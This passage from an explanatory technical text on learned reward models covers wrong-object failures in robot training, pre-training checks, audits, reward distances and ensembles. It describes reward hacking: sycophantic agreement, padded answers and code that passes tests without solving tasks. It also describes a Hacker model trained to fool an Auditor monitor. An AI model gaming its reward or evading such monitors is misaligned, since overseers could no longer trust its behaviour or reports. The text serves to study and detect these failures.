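At the best policy, no such move brings a gain, so these two amounts are equal for every pair of attempts. That is possible only if $\ln\left(p(i)/p_0(i)\right)$ equals $r_i/\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for all attempts. Therefore

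$$p(i) = \frac{p_0(i)\,e^{r_i/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each attempt's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty weight, then rescales. The earlier table of thrown cups comes from the same formula.

For the drawer task, the scores of the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. With a penalty weight of 1, the calculation is as follows.

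| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | 58% |

The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both rise, while the share of fumbles falls. The table uses the mean score of each class for every attempt in it. Real scores vary within a class, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest ones, so the actual shares would differ somewhat.

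When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1 + r/\tau$, and the rule becomes simpler. The share of an outcome $c$ is multiplied by about

$$1 + \frac{\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}}{\tau}$$

where $\bar{r}_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar{r}$ is the mean over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall mean. The many fumbles held that mean down to 0.32, so wrong-object failures could grow without outscoring successes. If the scores in the table stayed constant and the penalty gradually weakened, the wrong-object share would keep growing until it reached about 37%. Only then would the average attempt score 0.61, and successes begin to displace wrong-object failures.

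Luo and colleagues made a more exact calculation by reweighting all 512 attempts individually, with the penalty weight chosen to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. It predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Across all eight Robometer runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the formula underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures. The formula can only change the relative frequency of attempts that the starting policy already makes, while real training also creates new behavior. It was also only an approximation for these runs, because they limited the size of each update instead of applying a KL penalty.

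A simpler set of experiments, in which training could change only how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise sequences, matched the formula more closely. Across 26 comparisons, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. In two of the drawer runs, Robometer gave its highest scores to sequences that opened the wrong drawer, and training concentrated on them. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64 while successes fell from 10 to 4. The same process can therefore produce either rising success with more wrong-object failures or the familiar collapse in success, depending on which attempts score highest and how strongly training favors them.

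Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to explain why language models may agree with users' false beliefs more often after training on human preferences. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than answers that correct the user. They also show that the change is small when the model almost never or almost always agrees, because there is then little probability to move.

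### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so engineers can use it to check a reward model before training with it. The check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once under the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

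In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could take the place of any other attempt, so it should be compared with the mean over all attempts. In the stacking task, the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, the policy tended to reach for the same place and pick up the other cube. A stack with the decoy was therefore the alternative to a stack with the target, so those two should be compared with each other.

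Robometer generally gave higher scores to stacks that used a cube from the second of the two positions. With the near-red decoy in that position and the target in the first, stacks with the decoy averaged 0.67 and correct stacks averaged 0.55. As the check predicted, training went badly, raising the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, putting the target in the favored position, training eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88%.

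In a third arrangement, the decoy was again in the second position but was blue in half of the attempts. Robometer gave low scores to stacks with the blue cube, which lowered the average reward for choosing the second position. The policy chose by position regardless of the decoy's color, so training on both decoys also eliminated wrong-object stacks with the near-red cube.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, two of which used a repaired reward.

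| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong-object | Mean score, competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer study, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
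| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colors | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held. The rise from 14% to 16% with the repaired reward was no larger than the rise with true completion. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training, all except those for the two studies that trained on Robometer's success probability in the drawer task.

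The check predicts the direction of a change but not its size. The gap between the two means was smaller with Robometer's recipe than in the second drawer study, yet wrong-object failures rose more. This mismatch is partly because the rewards use different scales.

Choosing the right comparison also requires some knowledge of the policy. With the target in the second position, stacks with the decoy averaged 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. An engineer who used the comparison from the drawer task would have rejected a reward that worked well. Only the experiment with swapped cubes showed which attempts competed.

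The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person could label the attempts by watching the videos, which would take between two and nine hours at a minute per attempt. That is reasonable for a manufacturer but a lot to ask of a dish robot's owner. Luo and colleagues also scored videos of the starting policy on the physical arm. Wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, against 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given the right warning there too, although only ten of the 120 trials were wrong-object failures.

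The check covers only failures that someone has decided in advance to label. A dish robot could pass a check for choosing the wrong cup and still learn to put the correct cup away dirty. The starting policy also has to make those failures often enough to measure. If it made a mistake once in 1,000 attempts, a check with 512 attempts would have about a 60% chance of missing it.

### Putting the other objects back

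Several simple responses to a failed check did not work. Training for less time reduced the harm but also the benefit. In the second drawer study, a quarter of the training raised wrong-object failures by only 0.7 points, but it raised success by only 1.1 points. Another response was to subtract an attempt's score under the instruction "open the top drawer" from its score under the correct instruction. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer gave successes higher scores under the wrong instruction.

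Luo and colleagues also tried withholding reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved more than a millimeter. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training with this rule lowered successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

A small classifier that predicted success worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 drawer attempts labeled by the simulator and used its predictions as the reward in the second drawer study. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying its predictions by Robometer's scores gave almost the same result, so Robometer added little to the classifier. But the classifier needed labels for that task, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

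Their main fix needs no outcome labels. After an attempt, the simulator recreates the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It keeps the robot and the object named in the instruction where they were at that moment, returns every other object to its starting position and renders a new image. Robometer then scores the new images using the original instruction. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new images show the upper drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

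This lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures in the starting policy's drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19 but hardly changed the mean for successes. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, three training runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but acted on the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. Producing new images without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting them.

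The evidence covers two tasks, each with an obvious wrong object. The repair also needs a simulator that can recreate a scene with some objects moved. A dish robot learning in its owner's kitchen can't photograph the shelf as it would have looked if the robot had never touched the red mug. A manufacturer could train the robot in simulation first, as Luo and colleagues did for the physical arm, but that would not help with later learning in the home. Vague instructions add another difficulty. "Put the dishes away" doesn't name a particular dish, so someone would have to decide which objects to reset.

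Resetting the other objects also hides what the robot did to them. If it knocks over a wine glass on the way to the blue mug, the new images show the glass still standing, and the attempt can get full credit. In the drawer task, the share of all attempts, successful or not, that pulled the upper drawer open still rose by 4.7 points with the repaired reward. Rewarding true completion had almost the same effect, since it also measures only the middle drawer. Protecting the rest of the kitchen would require a separate penalty for disturbing it, and the millimeter rule shows that a poorly designed penalty can stop the robot from learning the task.

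## Testing whether a reward model still matches human judgment

The four-step check before training covers only what the starting policy does. After a robot has trained on a frozen reward model for weeks, it behaves differently, and its owner may want different things. Asking the owner again is the most direct way to find out whether the model's scores still match the owner's judgment.

### Auditing recent rollouts

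An audit measures how often a reward model agrees with a person who judges a random sample of the robot's latest rollouts without seeing the model's scores. A model trained on button presses agrees when it correctly predicts whether the person approves of a rollout. A model trained on comparisons agrees when it gives the higher score to the rollout the person prefers.

Suppose the dish robot's model matched 90% of the owner's judgments when its developers tested it on presses they had kept out of training. It now matches the owner on 75 of 100 new rollouts. The standard error of that 75% is

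$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.043$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 66% to 84%. The old figure of 90% lies well outside it, so the fall is real. Even if the 90% also came from only 100 judgments, the interval for the fall would run from about 5 to 25 points, which still excludes zero. With only 20 new rollouts, the interval around 75% would run from 56% to 94%, and the owner couldn't tell whether the figure had fallen.

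A real fall in agreement can have causes other than the model. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people rating with two buttons repeated only about three-quarters of their own ratings, so 75% agreement may be close to the most any model could reach. Agreement can also fall as the robot improves and its attempts become harder to tell apart. Showing the owner some rollouts twice measures the owner's consistency, which can be compared with how often the model agrees with the owner.

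Random samples often miss rare behavior. If the robot now throws one cup in 100, a sample of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no throws. Including extra high-scoring rollouts helps, because training makes those more common. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a language-model study in which a reward model predicted human preferences less well among the responses it scored highly.

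If the owner judges a larger share of the high-scoring rollouts than of the rest, the results need reweighting to estimate overall agreement. Suppose the owner judges 50 of the 100 highest-scoring rollouts and 50 of the other 900, and agrees with the model on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. Overall agreement is then about 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%, not the unweighted 70%. The 60% agreement on the highest-scoring rollouts is still the more worrying figure. The other rollouts matter too, because only they can reveal good behavior that the model underrates.

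Regular small audits can show when a problem began, but their results are noisy. With 25 rollouts a week, the 95% interval around an agreement rate of 75% is 17 points either way, so it makes sense to pool results from several weeks. An owner who tests for a change every week at the 95% level can expect two or three false alarms a year.

### Separating model errors from changed preferences

A frozen reward model gives an old rollout the same score every time. If the owner judges old rollouts again and agrees with the model less than before, the owner's judgments must have changed.

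| Agreement on old rollouts, judged again | Agreement on new rollouts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | The robot now does things the model scores badly |
| 75% | 75% | The owner's judgments have changed |
| 75% | 60% | Both |

The old rollouts should be ones the developers kept out of training, because the reward model may have overfitted the owner's original answers about the rollouts it was trained on. Mixing old and new rollouts keeps the owner from treating them differently.

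The direction of the changes helps distinguish a new standard from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose the owner reverses 15 of 100 old judgments, 12 from approval to disapproval and three the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the owner has probably become stricter.

An owner who starts grading a robot more strictly may still want the same things, because people judge a robot partly against its usual behavior. Asking the owner to compare two old rollouts reduces the effect of this shifting standard. If the owner used to choose the rollout where the handle points left and now chooses the one where it points right, their preference has probably changed.

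An audit also can't correct for the judge's own blind spots, such as a camera angle that makes a failed grasp look successful.

### Training a new policy from scratch

While a reward model and a policy are trained together, people's new feedback corrects the model's errors as the policy runs into them, so the policy's good behavior can make the model look sound when it isn't. McKinney and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn the task from the finished model alone. They froze the model, trained a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and measured that policy's performance with the true reward.

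Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each reward model, a program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, choosing the clip with the higher true reward more often than not. The researchers varied the original policy's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. At each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each, for a total of 50 new policies.

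The original policies improved with more practice, but the new ones got worse, which the researchers suspect happened because the comparisons had become too narrow. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the model learned little about how to get from stumbling to running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range. Similarly, a dish robot's reward model trained mostly on comparisons between neat placements and slightly neater ones may be useless to a robot that can't yet pick up a cup.

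A second experiment shows another cause of failure. An agent moved around a grid of 400 squares, divided into two rooms, and earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons provided little information about the other one, and the neural network scored some squares there far too high. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

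These failures are not universal. In a smaller grid world, McKinney and colleagues found no significant harm from extra practice. Their experiments also used simple true rewards and no human judges. Other results are similarly mixed:

- Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already run a brief version of the test on video games, and some of their frozen models also failed to train new agents properly.
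- Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested two reward models learned from demonstrations of a simple maze task. The policies trained alongside them had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as training on the true reward (−5.2), but new policies got −27.3 and −30.7. A reward model learned from comparisons passed, with −5.6.
- Metcalf and colleagues trained new policies on frozen REED rewards. The results were slightly worse for the two-legged walker and mixed or better for the four-legged one.
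- *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tried a milder version, in which an existing policy kept training on a frozen model. It matched a policy trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks.

In the 2026 work, the reward model for the continuous-control tasks was frozen just as the agent stopped exploring at random. Its training data probably included varied behavior, which would fit McKinney and colleagues' explanation.

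The retraining test takes a lot of computation, and it usually needs a simulator because few people would let an untrained robot practice with real dishes. Someone also has to judge the new policy. Gleave and colleagues point out that a new policy may fail because the learning algorithm failed, even though the reward was right, or may succeed even though the reward was faulty. Suppose the owner wants cups on the shelf, or on the counter if the shelf is full, and never on the floor unless both are full. If the model ranks the shelf first but the floor above the counter, the robot will do well in every test with an empty shelf but put the cup on the floor when the shelf is full.

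### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one would reveal that mistake. But very different reward values can lead to the same behavior, so subtracting one reward from the other isn't enough. The table shows three possible reward functions for a dish robot, each based on what happens to a cup in one step.

| What happens to the cup | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
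|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes onto the shelf | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Comes off the shelf | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Stays on the shelf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and C differ in only one row, but a far-sighted robot trained on A will shelve the cup and leave it there, while one trained on C will keep taking it down and putting it back, which is a positive circuit. B looks unlike A but leads to the same best behavior because, with a discount factor of 0.9, B is A plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 10 for a cup on the shelf and 0 anywhere else.

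Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such harmless differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form. When the reward depends only on the state before a step, $s$, and the state after it, $s'$, the standard form is

$$C(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for moving from $s$ to a randomly chosen state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over all states. Adding a potential changes $R$ and these averages by amounts that cancel. For reward B, $m$ is 5 off the shelf and −5 on it, and $\bar{m}$ is 0. The reward for putting the cup on the shelf therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5. Repeating this calculation for every row turns both A and B into −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Reward C becomes −0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and −0.225.

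EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance from 0 to 1:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance either. If all four rows count equally, the distance from A is 0 to B and 0.67 to C.

A small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a robot can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward, even in a changed environment. The limit is useful only if the sample covers the steps the robot will take. In the maze task, the two models learned from demonstrations, whose new policies had failed, were 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward, while the model learned from comparisons was only 0.07 away. Gleave and colleagues also built a misleading reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a false goal, which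 gave more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on a sample of random movement, which rarely reached the false goal, but 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert movement. Policies trained on this reward did about as badly as the worst of the others, with a return of −30.4.

EPIC also pairs states at random, including pairs no robot could produce, such as a cup in the dishwasher at one moment and on the shelf the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate.

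*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that take account of what the robot's actions do and ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible results without changing its average. For an action that succeeds 80% of the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 0.8 for either result. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

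STARC distances can be hard to estimate in practice. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose real distance was 0. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the true reward and its exact opposite. The estimates ranked the tested rewards in the expected order, but a developer couldn't use a fixed cutoff to decide whether a reward was safe.

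Both distances need a reference reward, but an absent owner leaves only a record of button presses. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks and suggest training a reference model on a large set of human judgments. If the reference model is within 0.10 of the true reward and a second model is within 0.05 of the reference, the second model is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.10. They also suggest grouping models trained by different methods, on the theory that a large group is more likely to be right. However, models trained on the same button presses can share the same gaps.

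### Looking for exploitation without new judgments

Two methods from February 2026 look for signs that a policy is exploiting its reward model, without asking people to judge each new response. The first, from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model called the Hacker to get high scores from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection by a second network, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers computed just before the final score, to estimate whether a response is genuine.

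The exploits tested were flattering agreement with users, padded answers, and code that passes tests without solving the problem. Among 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploits an average of 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21, so the reward model's activations contained information that its score did not reflect. When the Auditor's estimates were used to reduce the reward for suspect responses during training, one language model's rate of cheating on code fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, still above its rate of 3.8% before any reward training.

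The Auditor was much worse at detecting kinds of cheating it had not trained on. After training on flattery or padding, it detected cheating on code with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than chance. The method also depends on human judgment, because its examples of genuine responses come from people's earlier preferences.

The second method, IR3, works backward from behavior. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare a language model's responses before and after training and fit a reward that would explain the change. This reverses the exponential formula from the previous section. Suppose training raises a dish robot's use of the rim grip from 10% to 50% and lowers its use of the middle grip from 90% to 50%. With a penalty weight of 1, the rim grip must have scored higher by

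$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 2.2$$

An auditor could then ask whether the owner really likes the rim grip that much. IR3 needs no access to the original reward model. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. IR3 then splits the reconstructed reward into recognizable features, such as needless caveats, and flags those that are unusually strong in known examples of cheating. It detected cheating with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward's score. But it needs about 100 to 500 known examples of cheating, so someone must already know what the cheating looks like.

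Both methods were developed for language models and would be harder to apply to robots. A Hacker can safely write thousands of bad answers, but a robot looking for exploits around wine glasses could break them, so it would need a simulator. IR3 worked best with at least 50,000 pairs of responses to the same prompts, and a robot would need pairs of attempts from matching starting scenes. The closest robot counterpart is the work by Luo and colleagues on wrong-object failures, which relies on labeled outcomes. Neither method can detect that an owner has changed their mind, because that information is not in the reward model or the robot's behavior.

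### Measuring outcomes separately

The reward model's own scores can't show whether training has gone well. In the second drawer study by Luo and colleagues, Robometer's average score rose by nearly the same amount whether the robot trained on Robometer (0.061) or on the simulator's measurement of the drawer (0.056). But wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 percentage points when the robot trained on Robometer and fell slightly when it trained on the simulator's measurement. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring training with outcome measurements that don't depend on the reward.

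A second reward model trained on the same data is a poor check on the first because it may make the same mistakes. A sensor in the shelf is more independent and costs little per cup, but it can't detect a dirty cup or a handle pointing the wrong way. An owner who opens the cupboard can notice both and can't be fooled by a camera angle.

The main burden of an audit is the owner's time. At a minute each, judging 100 rollouts takes an hour and 40 minutes, about 2% of the time needed to judge every attempt in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs. Rare failures take longer to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 100 attempts, the owner would have to judge about 300 rollouts, which would take five hours. Measuring a difference precisely also takes many trials. Even with Luo and colleagues' 120 trials per reward on a physical arm, the 95% interval for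 the gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and true completion ran from about 4 to 25 percentage points. Each audit applies only to the policy the robot had at the time, so the owner has to repeat it as long as the robot keeps learning.

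## Deciding when to rely on the learned reward

An audit measures a reward model's average accuracy, but the robot has to decide what to do in a particular case, such as when there is a glass in front of it. It can take the action the model scores highest, choose something safer, or stop and call a person. Any rule for choosing has to rely on things the robot can detect, such as whether somebody is watching, how much feedback it has had about this situation, or how much several reward models disagree.

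### Trying new actions only under supervision

A robot that has a reliable way to put cups away should keep using it while alone, and look for better ways only when somebody is there to stop it. Faulkner and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called attention-modified policy shaping, or AMPS.

AMPS extends a method introduced by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, which treats a press of "good" or "bad" as a statement that an action was right or wrong, not as an amount of reward. For each action in each situation, the robot records $\Delta$, the number of "good" presses minus the number of "bad" ones. If each press is correct with probability $C$, the chance that the action is good is

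$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an action getting three "good" presses and one "bad" one is proportional to $C^3(1-C)$ if the action is good and to $(1-C)^3C$ if it is bad. If both were equally likely beforehand, the common factors cancel and only the difference of two presses matters. With feedback that is 90% reliable ($C = 0.9$), an action with no feedback has a 50% chance of being good. One net approval raises this to 90%, and two raise it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%.

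The robot also learns from a task reward. It multiplies each action's chance of being good by the probability that ordinary reinforcement learning would choose it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This method did best in six of eight simulated tests with two video games, and action biasing did best in the other two.

AMPS keeps two further lists for each situation, one of actions the teacher has seen and one of actions with more approvals than disapprovals. It then works as follows:

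1. While somebody is watching, the robot chooses at random, with equal probability, between trying an action the person has not seen and repeating an approved one.
2. While nobody is watching, it chooses only among approved actions.
3. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping with all the available actions.

The robot stores approval counts for particular actions in particular situations, not a general reward model like TAMER's. Approval for shelving a mug therefore has no effect on how it handles a wine glass. When it first encounters a glass, it has no approved actions to choose from, so it goes back to ordinary policy shaping and sometimes experiments. AMPS makes an unattended robot safer only in situations where people have already judged its actions. Faulkner and colleagues suggest letting the robot borrow approved actions from similar situations, but it could then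 misjudge which situations are similar, as a reward model can.

The first test of AMPS used a simulated robot that pushed a cup to a marked spot at the edge of a table. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the spot, lost 125 if the cup fell off, and lost 1 for any other move. A program played the teacher and responded to 90% of moves while it was "attentive". Over 100 attempts, AMPS earned more total reward than ordinary policy shaping, especially when the teacher was rarely attentive.

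| Teacher's attention | Extra total reward with AMPS |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of ten attempts | 44% |
| Half of the attempts | 26% |
| All of the attempts | 6% |

The evidence from real teachers is weaker. Fourteen people came to supervise a robot arm doing the same task, but the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error. Each of the other ten gave feedback for ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for five, gave feedback for four more and left the robot alone for the last one. Over these 20 attempts, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.79). The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation up to attempt 150. AMPS earned about 14% more reward in the simulated attempts, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.085).

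### Calling the owner over

With AMPS, the owner decides when to watch, and may have their back turned when the robot picks up its first plate. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) lets the robot ask for attention instead. The robot calls the teacher when no action in the current situation has received more approvals than disapprovals, provided it has taken a minimum number of actions since its last call.

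Twelve people tried to copy out a list of words by hand while teaching a robot arm to sort four cups by color. Each person did this three times, and each time the robot took 12 actions.

| Who chose when to give feedback | Words copied | Actions that got feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The person (AMPS) | 77 | 5.8 |
| A fixed schedule, every third action | 120 | 4.0 |
| The robot (Active AMPS) | 136 | 3.0 |

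With Active AMPS, people gave 48.5% less feedback than with AMPS and did 77.5% more of their own work. Most of that increase came from telling people when to come, since the fixed schedule alone raised their output by 57%. Letting the robot choose the moments raised it by another 13%. The methods did not differ significantly in how annoying people rated the robot or in how well it learned, though it had little time to learn in only 12 actions.

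A longer simulation suggests that choosing when to ask for the teacher's attention matters more over time. Over 100 attempts at the task, Active AMPS needed attention for about 19 actions, compared with 185 on the fixed schedule (89.9% fewer), and earned 11% more reward.

The rule has a serious weakness for an owner whose wishes may change, because the robot never asks about a situation again once any action in it has one net approval. In one practice run, it had stopped asking by its 73rd action. If the approval was a mistake, or the owner later wants the cups on another shelf, the robot still won't ask. The robot in the study also waited for the person to arrive before it went on, and a robot whose owner has gone to work could wait all day.

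### What a mistake would cost

AMPS and Active AMPS treat one net approval as enough, whether the robot is holding a plastic cup or a wine glass. A better rule would also account for the damage a mistake could do. Suppose shelving a wine glass properly is worth 1, leaving it in the dishwasher is worth 0, and breaking it is worth -10. Calling the owner, who always knows whether the planned action is right, subtracts 0.2 for the interruption. If the action has probability $p$ of being good, acting is worth $p - 10(1-p)$ on average, and asking is worth $p - 0.2$.

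| Choice | One net approval (90%) | Two net approvals (98.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| Ask | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Leave the glass | 0 | 0 |

The robot should ask the owner after one net approval and act after two. If it can't reach the owner after one, it should leave the glass where it is. Dropping a plastic cup loses only 1, so acting after one net approval is worth 0.80, and asking would waste the owner's time.

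These choices depend on how reliable the button presses are. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people rating with two buttons gave the same rating again 76.3% of the time. If their mistakes were random, each rating was right about 86% of the time. After two net approvals, an action would then be only 97.5% likely to be good, just below the 98% at which acting becomes better than asking. If the owner always watches from the same misleading angle, a second approval may add no information.

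### Disagreement among reward models

A robot with a learned reward model instead of approval counts needs some other sign that it has reached unfamiliar territory. One common approach is to train several reward models on the same judgments, starting each from different random values. The group is called an ensemble. Its members should give similar scores where the judgments leave little room for doubt and different scores elsewhere. The robot can then subtract their disagreement from their average score:

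$$\text{cautious score} = \bar{r} - k\,s$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the models' scores, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose five models learned from an owner's judgments about sturdy mugs and one thin teacup, and the robot now has to pick up a wine glass. With $k = 1$, the scores are as follows.

| Action | Scores from the five models | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious score |
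|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip | 1.5, 0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Light grip | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The robot would grip the glass firmly if it considered only the mean. With the penalty, it uses the light grip, as it would for any $k$ above about 0.54.

Reward models trained on comparisons need an adjustment before their scores can be checked against each other, because each model's zero point is arbitrary. Two models could rank every pair of options the same way and still give scores 10 points apart, which would look like strong disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero.

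In experiments with language models, 25 reward models of each size were trained for each task, and they had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when the models picked the best of 16 responses, two models built on separately trained base models made different choices more than half the time on two of the tasks. Disagreement also grew as a language model was trained using one of the reward models. Ensembles of five gave better results than single models, particularly when each member had its own base model. They also added to the benefit of a KL penalty, so engineers can use both.

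Disagreement between reward models can also guide exploration. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adds a bonus where its reward models disagree, so that the policy visits situations where the reward is uncertain and people can then compare the results. This makes sense in a simulator while people are still answering questions. A kitchen robot could receive a bonus for disagreement while its owner is watching and a penalty after the owner leaves, which would apply the principle behind AMPS to a learned reward model.

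*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) objects that many systems estimate this kind of uncertainty while learning from preferences, but then treat the predicted reward as correct when they train the policy. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used disagreement only to choose which clips to show people.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. Suppose each model's score is the true value plus an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $e_i$ of its own:

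$$r_i = V + b + e_i$$

When the robot compares two models' scores, $V$ and the shared error $b$ cancel, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors. So $b$ has no effect on the measured disagreement, however large it is. If the models' own errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 25 models reduces that standard deviation to 0.2 but leaves $b$ unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that the number of judges matters less than how their errors are related. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

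Shared errors often come from gaps in the training judgments. If every mug the owner approved was blue, all five models may learn to reward blue cups. Random starting values make the models differ somewhat. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same responses differently. But these differences don't cover interpretations of the judgments that none of the models has learned.

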